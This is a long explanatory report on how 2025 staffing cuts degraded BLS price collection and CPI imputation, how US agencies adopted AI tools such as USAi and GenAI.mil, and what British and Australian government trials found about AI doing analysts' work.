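In April 2025 BLS stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, and in June it stopped in Buffalo, New York. It also suspended an average of about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas where it collects prices. The bureau wrote publicly that it needed to "align survey workload with resource levels". An email to economists attributed the reductions to a staffing shortage and said they would last until the hiring freeze ended, according to NewsNation's *Inflation data threatened by government hiring freeze as tariffs loom*.

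Suppose a loaf of bread cost $4.00 last month at each of the four stores that BLS samples in one area. This month a price collector records $4.12, $4.08 and $4.04 at three of them but can't get to the fourth. BLS assumes that the missing price rose by the average of the other three, about 2 percent, to $4.08. This is called home-cell imputation because the estimate comes from the same product in the same area. The result is the same as if BLS had left the fourth store out.

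If the collector has left and BLS has no bread prices from the area, it uses different-cell imputation, which keeps the type of product but takes the price change from a wider area. If bread rose by 0.5 percent in that wider area, BLS estimates $4.02 at all four stores. If local prices actually rose by 2 percent, the estimated increase for this cell is 1.5 percentage points too low.

As a last resort, BLS carries the old price forward. The bread stays at $4.00, and the estimate is 2 points too low.

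Different-cell imputation was uncommon before the cuts, accounting for 9 percent of imputed prices in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). The National Association of Manufacturers' *BLS Hiring Freeze Affects Inflation Data Accuracy* reports that the share was 29 percent by April, twice the share in any month of the previous five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes later figures in *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026), which it updates monthly.

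| Month | Different-cell share of imputed prices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 8% | Reuters |
| February 2025 | 9% | Bloomberg Law |
| April 2025 | 29% | National Association of Manufacturers |
| June 2025 | 35% | Reuters |
| August 2025 | 36% | Bloomberg Law |
| December 2025 | 40% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| April 2026 | 40% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| October 2026 | 38% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

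These are shares of the prices that BLS had to estimate, not of all prices in the index. If BLS estimated 10 percent of all prices, a 38 percent share would mean that fewer than 4 percent of all prices came from other areas. But BLS described the reductions as temporary, and a year and a half later the share was higher than when economists first warned about it.

### Error and bias

An estimate for one cell can be badly wrong without much effect on the national inflation figure, because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose BLS borrows price changes for 100 equally weighted cells, and each estimate is typically off by 1.5 points, some too high and some too low. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the 100 cells will typically be off by 0.15 points, which is 1.5 divided by the square root of 100.

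Averaging over many cells does not remove bias. If prices in the 100 cells are all rising 1.5 points faster than in the areas BLS uses as substitutes, the average will be 1.5 points too low. Different-cell imputation therefore leaves the national index unbiased only if inflation is about the same, on average, in the areas where BLS has stopped collecting prices and the areas it uses instead. Economists told Reuters they expected the method to make the index more volatile but not biased.

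The Bureau of Labor Statistics tested the effect of leaving out Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo by recalculating past inflation without them. Its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025) covers 77 months, from January 2019 to May 2025. On average, the recalculated 12-month inflation rate differed from the official one by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. After rounding, it was the same in 52 months, a tenth of a point higher in 14 and a tenth lower in 11.

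That is good evidence against a large bias from dropping the three cities. It also means the published inflation rate would have been different in about a third of the months. Governments and employers use the index to adjust pensions and wages, and a difference of a tenth of a point would change a $2,000 monthly payment by $2.

The simulation leaves out the 15 percent cut to the sample outside the three dropped cities, and that cut probably removed more prices than dropping the cities did. BLS also did not measure the effect on indexes for single regions or products, where errors are less likely to cancel out. The outside statisticians on the bureau's technical advisory committee might have pressed it on both points, but the Labor Department had ended the committee a few months earlier.

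BLS needs fewer price collectors for some products. In 2025 it replaced its survey of leased cars with transaction data from a vendor and found another source for wireless phone service. The bureau also already uses software to code injury reports. But collectors still have to visit or call businesses to get most of the prices in the index.

### Response rates, budgets and the shutdown

Some of the bureau's problems predate the 2025 cuts. Response rates for its price surveys have been falling for two decades, and the decline accelerated during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve working paper *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter* reports that about 40 percent of observations in the housing survey are now missing because people don't respond. It warns that the bureau's estimates of the missing rents may be biased, because the likelihood of a response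 depends on things the estimates don't account for, such as the type of building. More collectors might persuade some of these people to answer, but BLS would still need a better way to estimate rents for the rest.

The Congressional Research Service was somewhat reassured that revisions had not become significantly larger than before the pandemic. This is limited reassurance, because people who never answer a survey don't cause revisions.

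Adjusted for inflation, the BLS budget had already fallen by 17 percent between fiscal years 2009 and 2024, under presidents of both parties. This left the bureau with little to spare when the hiring freeze began. By 2026 the decline had reached 21 percent.

But budgets and response rates had both been declining gradually for years, so they cannot explain why different-cell imputation tripled between February and April 2025. The timing and the bureau's own email suggest that the staffing shortage caused the increase. Many price collectors work part-time, and under a hiring freeze BLS could not easily replace those who left.

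BLS has started advertising for collectors again, partly because it is updating the areas it covers to match the 2020 census. It planned to begin collecting prices in Sacramento, one of six new areas that year, in October 2026, according to the Citrus Heights Messenger's *Sacramento Selected as New Sample Area for the Consumer Price Index* (2026). In all, it will add 14 areas and drop 14. This will make the sample more representative but will not necessarily restore the price collection that BLS suspended elsewhere.

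Separately, the government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 prevented staff from collecting survey prices for October, so BLS carried old ones forward. When prices are rising, this makes inflation look too low. For most goods and services, BLS could correct the error as soon as it collected new prices in November or December.

Errors in the rent index took longer to correct, because BLS surveys each group of homes only every six months. If rents were rising steadily by 3 percent a year, or about 0.25 percent a month, the index would show no increase for October. The error would remain until BLS surveyed the same homes again in April 2026, when the index would show a one-month rise of about 0.5 percent, twice the true rate, to make up for the missed increase.

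BLS economists knew that unchanged prices were "an unlikely economic reality". The bureau could have estimated October's rents from recent trends, but it had no tested method and no time to consult the public on one. The bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* also cites the risk that outsiders would see a last-minute change based on its staff's judgment as data manipulation. Trump had made the same accusation when he fired McEntarfer three months earlier.

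## AI tools offered in place of staff, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 staff of DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, reportedly told managers at one agency that they planned to automate most of its jobs. Officials who later spoke on the record usually said only that AI would help a smaller staff keep up. They gave reasons unrelated to AI for most of the cuts to analytic offices. Agencies gave millions of people access to AI tools, but mostly after the first waves of resignations.

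### Plans for AI to do the work

The boldest plans were at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and office space for other agencies. Thomas Shedd, a Musk ally who had just taken over its technology unit, told staff that GSA's new head was pursuing an "AI-first strategy", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*. He described AI coding agents that every agency could use, and believed software could take over much of the government's work, particularly in finance. The plans also included a chatbot to analyze GSA's contracts, according to beSpacific's *Elon Musk’s AI Fuelled War on Human Agency*.

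The report that DOGE wanted to automate a majority of GSA's jobs comes from one unnamed person, cited in *In Chaotic Washington Blitz, Elon Musk’s Ultimate Goal Becomes Clear*, a Washington Post article reprinted by The Jackpot. The article also quotes an unnamed official who was watching DOGE closely: "The end goal is replacing the human workforce with machines." Commentators often repeated this line, but it is an observer's account of DOGE's aims, not a statement of policy.

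In a memo in the spring of 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for automation, particularly at headquarters, and for fewer civilian positions. He also wanted to reduce duplication and bureaucracy, as Olay (2025) reported in *Hegseth Orders Civilian Workforce Realignment in DOD, Reopens DRP*. He reopened the deferred resignation program to nearly all the department's civilians and wrote that exemptions "should be rare". That is an odd way to prepare for automation, because people would leave when the offer suited them, whether or not software could do their jobs.

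DOGE came closest to giving AI an analyst's job with its "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (Schneier on Security), DOGE intended to use the tool to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. To judge whether a rule is worth repealing, someone has to choose a baseline, as NHTSA's analysts did for the braking rule.

### Plans for AI to help a smaller staff

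Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, made the clearest public link between AI and the cuts. In an August 2025 interview, Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025), he said the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the loss of thousands of employees. He had in mind using AI for "manual, repeatable tasks" and for gathering the data needed for decisions that a person would still make.

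The EPA's budget proposal for 2026 sought deep staff cuts and suggested that much greater use of AI would help make up for them, as Reilly and Willson (2025) reported in *Trump takes aim at EPA staffing levels, popular programs*.

By 2026 GSA was also describing AI as help for its staff. Its deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, wanted to save one million hours of work, a year's work for about 480 full-time employees. In Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026), Lynch said the aim was to "not replace people" but to move them to more valuable work. He added that this would help with the agency's "workforce challenges", since GSA had lost staff over the past year.

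Whether an AI tool replaces staff or helps those who remain depends partly on timing. If an employee resigns in April and a chatbot takes over the work in September, the chatbot didn't cause the job loss, but the agency now relies on it for work a person used to do.

Lynch said the smaller staff had not slowed GSA down, but AI had evidently not made up for every staff shortage. He had asked senior leaders for problems they lacked the staff to solve, and had chosen 30 employees to work on five of them in addition to their normal jobs.

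Critics doubted that AI could make up for lost expertise. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked in the Biden administration, told Government Executive that AI works well when employees lead its adoption. He said that firing experts and then trying to replace "their years of knowledge and experience" does not work. He and Barbaccia were partly talking about different jobs. Collating data is repeatable, while deciding whether a survey figure looks wrong often isn't, and the agencies lost people who did each kind of work.

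### Whether the cuts and the AI push were one plan

Some outside commentators inferred early on that AI and the cuts were connected. *AI and Civil Service Purges*, published on Schneier on Security in February 2025, suggested that DOGE's use of AI to look for spending cuts might lead to automation replacing human jobs. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* argued that speculation about extremely capable AI shaped the thinking behind DOGE.

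In *What DOGE taught us about AI and federal workers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026), Kristen Cordell and Adrian Brown call the cuts "political, not technological". Cordell was a senior adviser at the State Department until August 2025, and Brown runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and the economy.

The official explanations mostly support Cordell and Brown. Hegseth cited redundancy when he cut the weapons testing office, and Tulsi Gabbard called the Office of the Director of National Intelligence bloated. Neither said that AI would take over the analysis. EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin justified layoffs as a responsible use of tax dollars, according to GovWin's *EPA FY 2026*. The Miami Herald reported that Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, described the 2025 departures as a reshaping that targeted weak performers and made room for needed skills.

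The pattern of departures also makes a single plan unlikely. More than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service lost 63 people who had been working on AI, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). An administration that planned to replace staff with AI would have had good reason to keep these workers. Some people at DOGE may still have wanted AI to replace staff, since they did not control who accepted the resignation offer.

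Agencies were already adopting generative AI before the cuts. According to FedTech, GAO found that generative AI use at 11 agencies grew ninefold between 2023 and 2024.

### The tools arrive

GSA gave its staff a chatbot called GSAi in early 2025. In April it started OneGov, a program that negotiates software prices for the whole government as one customer. The first very cheap AI licenses followed that summer. In August, while employees were still signing deferred resignation agreements, the government licensed ChatGPT for all agencies for a dollar, according to Cordell and Brown.

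GSA expanded its chatbot that month into USAi, a platform where other agencies can try AI models at no up-front cost. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) describes it as a way to test models before buying them. USAi launched with models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Many who took the resignation offer had stopped working before it launched.

The Departments of State and Health and Human Services had started earlier. GAO lists both among 12 agencies that had publicly reported uses of generative AI in 2023 or 2024.

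The largest rollout was at the Pentagon, which introduced GenAI.mil in December 2025 for military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was its main commercial model until August 31, 2026, when the department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. About 3 million people were eligible to use them, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

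Low prices made it easy for agencies to adopt these tools quickly, but many of those prices are temporary. Government Executive reported that by August 2026 OneGov had agreements with more than two dozen technology companies, many with short-term discounts of as much as 70 to 90 percent. When a 90 percent discount ends, the price rises tenfold, and an agency that has lost the staff who used to do the work will find it harder to refuse to pay.

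### How a government chatbot works

A government chatbot usually combines a commercial language model with software that controls what the model receives and who can use it. Suppose an economist at BLS wants to know why the bureau changed its treatment of a price series several years ago. A typical system with document search would handle the question as follows:

1. The economist logs in, and the system looks up which files that person may open.
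2. The system searches those files for relevant passages. Many systems do this by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finding the lists closest to the one for the question.
3. It sends the model the question, the best passages and a set of standing instructions, such as to cite a document for every claim.
4. The model writes an answer, and the system records the exchange in a log.

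The search can find the reason for the change only if someone wrote it down and the agency added that document to the collection. Otherwise the model may still produce a plausible reason.

Whitman (2025) describes GSA's version, USAi, in *AI strategies and compliance plan*. It has a chat window for employees and a programming interface through which agencies can connect a model to their own software. It encrypts data, manages users' identities and logs how they use the models. A separate console lets agencies run the same tests on several models and compare the answers. For specialized work, someone at the agency still has to write those tests. For example, a toxicologist would have to choose the questions for a test of chemical assessments and mark the answers.

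Logs can help a reviewer reconstruct how a draft was written, if the agency keeps them. In August 2026, the National Archives issued guidance on which AI materials agencies must preserve. Graham (2026) reported in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* that no single rule covers every case. A reviewer who questions an estimate two years later may therefore have the finished document without the exchange with the AI tool that produced it.

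### What analysts can use the tools for

GSA's employees use the chatbot to draft documents and computer code, summarize meeting notes and look up policies, according to Whitman. GSA also uses models through the programming interface to summarize market research, correct errors in large datasets and compile references to regulations. An analyst working on a safety rule could use the same functions to sort public comments, write code for crash statistics and find earlier rules on the subject.

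The best current models could draft the whole analysis, including an argument for a particular baseline. Hale (2026) reported in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have already encouraged staff to use GenAI.mil for reports to Congress. Congress often orders such reports because it wants the department's own judgment.

Rules limit which data the tools can work with. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). In September 2026, the department was still planning to bring the newest commercial models to its secret and top secret networks. So an intelligence analyst could use GenAI.mil to summarize foreign news reports but not intercepted messages. The military has other AI software for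 classified work, such as the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources.

Statistical agencies promise confidentiality to the businesses and households that answer their surveys, so they can't put individual replies into a system that people outside the agency could search. An economist could ask a general chatbot about a published jobs figure, but might not be able to enter an employer's survey reply that looks wrong.

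### How many people use them

Officials have published several measures of AI use, mostly in speeches and interviews:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA staff who regularly use AI | About 15% (January 2025) | About 70% (June 2026) | Nextgov/FCW |
| Agencies on USAi | None (before August 2025) | More than 25 (June 2026) | Nextgov/FCW |
| Pentagon users of generative AI | About 80,000 (January 2025) | 1.7 million (September 2026) | Harper |
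| AI uses in the government's inventory | 1,757 (2024) | 3,611 (2025) | Government Executive |

The GSA figures come from Lynch, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). According to the same article, orders through OneGov had made AI services available to almost 3.4 million users. The government's main personnel database lists only about 2 million civilian employees, so this total must include many military users or contractors, or count some people more than once. It also counts everyone with access, many of whom may rarely use the services.

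The Pentagon's figures are more informative because they separate occasional users from frequent ones. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official's estimate that about 500,000 of the 1.7 million people who had tried the platform used it nearly every day. That is about one in six of the department's 3 million personnel. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, seems inconsistent with the 1.7 million total. Weekly users can't exceed total users, so either the 1.7 million figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

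None of these figures shows how many users are analysts, or whether they use the tools to fix grammar or to estimate the effects of a policy.

### The inventories of AI uses

Federal agencies must list their uses of AI each year. The White House budget office published the 2025 lists on April 14, 2026. FedScoop (2026) reported that the government shutdown had delayed the agencies' deadline. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase over 2024 at 105 percent. But CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133 instead of 1,757, which would make the increase 69 percent. The lower total may come from an earlier version of the 2024 list, before some agencies had reported.

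About half of the 3,611 federal AI uses (1,818) were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest were at stages such as planning or development. Common uses included summarizing text, analyzing data and making predictions, all of which analysts do.

The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses, 447, followed by NASA with 425. Both agencies also lost many employees and replaced few of them. But both do a lot of technical work that suits AI, and a list of uses does not show whether AI took over the work of anyone who left.

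The inventory also leaves out much of the chatbot use most relevant here. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial AI products together instead of listing each use, so an agency could give ChatGPT to every economist it employs without adding an entry for each task. The guidance also exempts the Defense Department from reporting, so GenAI.mil does not have to appear at all.

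Agencies may also misjudge which of their AI uses are high-impact. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact uses better and to write a strategy for generative AI (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). At GSA, a high-impact label triggers an impact statement and an independent evaluation, so an agency that mislabels a use can skip such checks.

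### The position in late 2026

In September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles. The order didn't change existing AI regulations or mark a technical advance, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). By mid-October, GSA had changed "AI" to "SI" on parts of its website (GSA, 2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders' names from the public site, so it is harder to tell who is responsible for its tools.

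The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has warned that the department does not have enough computing capacity for everything people want to do with AI. He wants to match each task with a model of the right size to reduce the cost.

Some agencies are using AI while they rehire. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, relies on Concierge AI to support its remaining staff while it fills critical positions, MeriTalk reported. A Treasury Department unit is recruiting technology staff and promoting AI at the same time, according to *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent* (Bracken, 2026). A technology official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of the cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

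## What government trials found about AI doing analysts' work

Much of the detailed evidence on whether AI can do an analyst's work comes from British government trials in 2024 and 2025. Civil servants who used a general-purpose AI office assistant estimated that it saved them about half an hour a day. In the tests most similar to analysts' work, AI sped up reading and sorting, but people still had to find gaps and fix drafts. None of the trials compared a smaller team using AI with a larger team without it, so they provide only partial evidence on whether AI can make up for the US cuts.

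### Users' own estimates

From September 30 to December 31, 2024, the British government gave 20,000 employees in 12 organizations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the 7,115 people who answered a survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Policy staff were less impressed than most and said Copilot handled nuance and conflicting sources poorly.

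Respondents estimated these savings, which nobody timed, by picking a range from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. The researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. They had no comparison group, and people who liked the tool were probably more likely to answer. Only 2 percent of respondents had never used Copilot, while usage records show that about 20 percent of license holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These measures are not identical, but the gap suggests that the average saving across all 20,000 people was lower than reported.

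Australia's government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months in 2024, with about 5,765 licenses at 56 agencies. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), participants estimated that they saved up to an hour when summarizing information, writing a first draft or searching for something. All were volunteers, and the figures for individual tasks came from only 330 people, The Decoder reported. Checking and editing Copilot's output used up some of the time saved. In one survey, 61 percent of managers could not confidently recognize Copilot's output, so they might not know which drafts needed a closer look.

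Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated in October 2026 that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week. Will reported the estimate without giving a method. The estimated saving is about 24 minutes per working day, close to the British figure, but the match is weak confirmation because the British figure is based on users' impressions.

### What happened when evaluators watched

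Britain's Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, tried to check its users' estimates. It gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 Copilot licenses to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 of the license holders kept a diary of their Copilot use for a week. If someone discarded the output, or did a task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted the time as lost. This adjustment cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6.

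The evaluators then watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot do short tasks. Another analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it. Accuracy scores run from 1 to 5, and times are in minutes and seconds:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
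| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

In their diaries, users said they believed Copilot saved them more than half an hour on data analysis tasks, but the people observed doing such tasks took longer with it and made more mistakes. Eleven people are too few for the result to be conclusive, and some may have been better at Excel than others.

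Usage records also cast doubt on the 26-minute figure. The department's license holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26. Copilot may have saved that much time on some drafting tasks, but it would not have on an email.

The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. But it had collected little data on that question, so the finding does not rule out a gain.

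### Evidence reviews with and without AI

An evidence review collects and summarizes the research on a question for policymakers, which is much closer to an analyst's job than writing emails. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two reviews of how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity. Two junior researchers with similar experience at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, did the reviews separately in early 2024, following the same instructions. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding papers.

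The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours, 23 percent less than the 117.75 hours for the review done without AI. Much of the saving came from analyzing the papers, which took 15 hours instead of 34. The researcher using AI completed a first draft in 36 fewer hours, but the government officials who had commissioned the work thought that draft was weaker. Revising it took 27 hours, compared with 18.25 for the other draft, which reduced the 36-hour saving by about a quarter.

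Egan and colleagues judged the finished reviews similar in quality, but only four of the 38 studies they cited appeared in both. Each review gave six explanations of how technology affects growth. The evaluators considered four of these similar, though some of these matches were generous. For example, they matched one review's finding that large firms can better absorb the cost of new technology with the other's finding that new technology lowers barriers for small firms. Both reviews recommended attention to smaller firms, but for different reasons.

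Only one researcher used each method, so no one can tell how much of the difference came from AI. Two people working without AI might also have chosen different studies.

A later pilot involved more people but had no comparison group. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers used AI tools on 19 research summaries for the British Foreign Office. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) sorted the researchers' comments into positive, negative and mixed. Comments on speed were 44 percent positive and 6 percent negative, while comments on quality were 22 percent positive and 28 percent negative.

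The researchers mainly used the chatbot to learn about a topic and clarify the question. They found all the tools less helpful for judging the quality of sources and for writing. Inexperienced staff most need help with judging sources, since a weak study can look as authoritative as a good one.

### Sorting replies to public consultations

When a government asks the public about a proposal, analysts usually read a sample of the replies, agree on a list of themes, and record which themes each reply mentions. The Incubator for AI, a team in the British government, built a tool called Consult that proposes the themes and assigns them to replies. Staff can correct it at both stages.

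Evaluators usually measure agreement between the tool and a reviewer with an F1 score, which they calculate for each reply and then average:

F1 = 2B ÷ (2B + T + R)

B is the number of themes that both the tool and the reviewer chose, T is the number only the tool chose, and R is the number only the reviewer chose. If the tool chooses themes 1 and 2 and the reviewer chooses 1, 2 and 3, the score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement.

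Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the team's later and much larger test on proposed changes to disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 replies. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. Britain's Department for Transport built a similar tool, which it evaluated in *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

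| Test | Reviewers saw the tool's answer first | Tool and reviewer (F1) | Two reviewers (F1) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier test | Makinson and colleagues |
| Water industry | Not stated | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | UK government |
| Disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 | 0.71 | Incubator for AI |
| Transport, blind test | No | 0.75 | n/a | Department for Transport |
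| Transport, live use | Yes | 0.93 | n/a | Department for Transport |

In the disability benefits test, reviewers agreed with the tool more closely than with one another, but they started from the tool's answer and could save it unchanged. They spent 19 seconds or less on half the replies. A reviewer who saved an answer without reading the reply would have agreed perfectly with the tool, while their agreement with another reviewer would have depended on what that person did. The two agreement scores also came from different sets of replies, and experts had given feedback on the themes in between.

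In the transport tests, the tool scored higher when people had seen its output first. It scored 0.75 against work people had done independently and 0.93 when people corrected its draft. It found 75 percent of the themes that people had identified on their own, but 90 percent of those on the final lists when staff had seen its suggestions first. The tests used different questions, so seeing the tool's output first may not explain the whole gap. The scores against independent work are still the better guide to what the tool can do alone.

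For the water review, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Checking every reply at 19 seconds each would have taken about 264 hours, so they probably checked only a sample. The government also said that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to match. A tool that matched each group 55 percent of the time, independently, would match at least one of them about 80 percent of the time. Consult also did slightly better than people on F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison.

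Consult was worse at identifying replies that its list of themes didn't cover. In the Scottish test it labeled replies "Other" 47 times, while reviewers did so 793 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes, and the reviewers later said that a longer list Consult had produced at the start included most of the missing themes. Someone who knows the subject therefore needs to check the list carefully before the tool applies it to thousands of replies.

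Mistakes on individual replies usually had little effect on which themes were most common, but there were exceptions. For one question that Makinson and colleagues chose as an example, Consult counted one theme 318 times and another 277 times. After reviewers corrected the results, the first theme's count fell to 250 and the second's rose to 329.

Analysts also have to do more than count themes. One engineer who finds a mistake in a cost estimate may matter more than a thousand people who dislike the proposal, but a ranking by frequency would put the engineer's comment near the bottom. To avoid this problem, the water review's staff separately read the replies from the main interested parties in detail. US agencies face the same problem when they answer comments on a proposed rule.

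BLS has long used software for a similar sorting job. Employers describe workplace injuries in a few words, and the software turns the descriptions into standard codes. If a warehouse worker strains their back lifting a box, the software has to identify the type of injury, the body part and the cause. BLS staff set the coding standard and check the results. The job suits automation because the bureau receives many similar reports and its staff can say what the right code is. If the staff who understand the standard leave, the software can keep assigning codes, but the bureau will find it harder to notice when a new kind of injury doesn't fit the existing ones.

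### From saved minutes to jobs

If 1,000 people with a 7.5-hour working day each save 26 minutes a day, they save 433 hours a day between them, which on paper equals about 58 full-time jobs. If their estimates leave out ten minutes a day spent checking AI output, the equivalent falls to about 36 jobs.

The saved time is spread across many employees, however, so it doesn't eliminate any one person's work. If an office dismisses one employee, the others have to find 450 minutes a day to cover that job. If each saves 26 minutes, that takes 18 people, so an office would need at least 19 employees before it could lose one. Those who remain would also have to be able to do the missing person's work, and a group of economists couldn't cover for a toxicologist.

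The US cuts were larger than these savings could cover. To make up for the 11.3 percent fall in staff at the agencies GAO reviewed, AI would have to take over about 54 minutes of every eight-hour workday. At the EPA, which lost 24 percent of its staff, the figure would be nearly two hours. Barrett's estimate for StateChat comes to 5 percent of a 40-hour week, or 24 minutes a day. Agencies can also make up the difference by dropping work, as several statistical agencies have done.

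Staff don't necessarily spend saved time on more output. At the Department for Business and Trade, some Copilot users spent it on strategic work, while others took training or a walk at lunch. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no rise in productivity. According to Highways Magazine, Britain's transport ministry estimates that its consultation tool could save £1.5 million to £4 million a year in "opportunity cost", meaning that staff would move to other activities.

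An AI tool can be worth buying even if it doesn't replace any staff. Australia's Treasury calculated that a Copilot license for a mid-level employee would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*.

Time savings are easier to turn into job cuts or lower spending when a tool takes over a whole task. The British government hopes Consult, which sorts replies to consultations, will save 75,000 days of work a year, equal to about 330 full-time jobs. Departments often pay contractors to do this sorting, and they could buy less of it without dismissing any analysts. This may be the strongest case in any of the trials for replacing human work with AI, but it covers only the sorting of replies and not the advice that follows.

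### How far the trials are out of date

Most of these trials used models far weaker than current ones, and researchers' advice has already changed once. Avis and colleagues cite two tests of ChatGPT by Haman and Školník. In 2023, the pair found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist, and they recommended against using it for research. Two years later, they tested ChatGPT with Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources, and strongly recommended it.

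METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

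The Foreign Office's rapid evidence reviews normally take six days, or about 45 hours. If METR's trend continued and applied to evidence reviews, within three months models would be able to complete half of these reviews successfully. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so the trend may not apply. Someone would also have to check the reviews to find out which ones were good.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI and its effects on society, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Coding an injury is mostly verifiable, because trained staff can check whether the code is right. NHTSA's choice of a baseline for its braking rule was open-ended, because no later measurement will show what carmakers would have done without the rule. Models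 are improving at both kinds of task, and METR also found improvement on work that is hard to score, but progress on open-ended work is harder to confirm.

The Excel result from 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do with a spreadsheet. Other findings should hold for longer, because a better model will not stop people from overestimating the time they save or from agreeing with an answer they have already seen.

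### What a fair test would look like

A fair test of whether AI can replace analysts would copy the change that agencies have made. An agency would randomly divide real assignments between a full team working without AI and a smaller team with the best current tools. It could also give some assignments to an AI system, with one generalist reviewing its work. Independent experts would score the results without knowing which team or system produced them.

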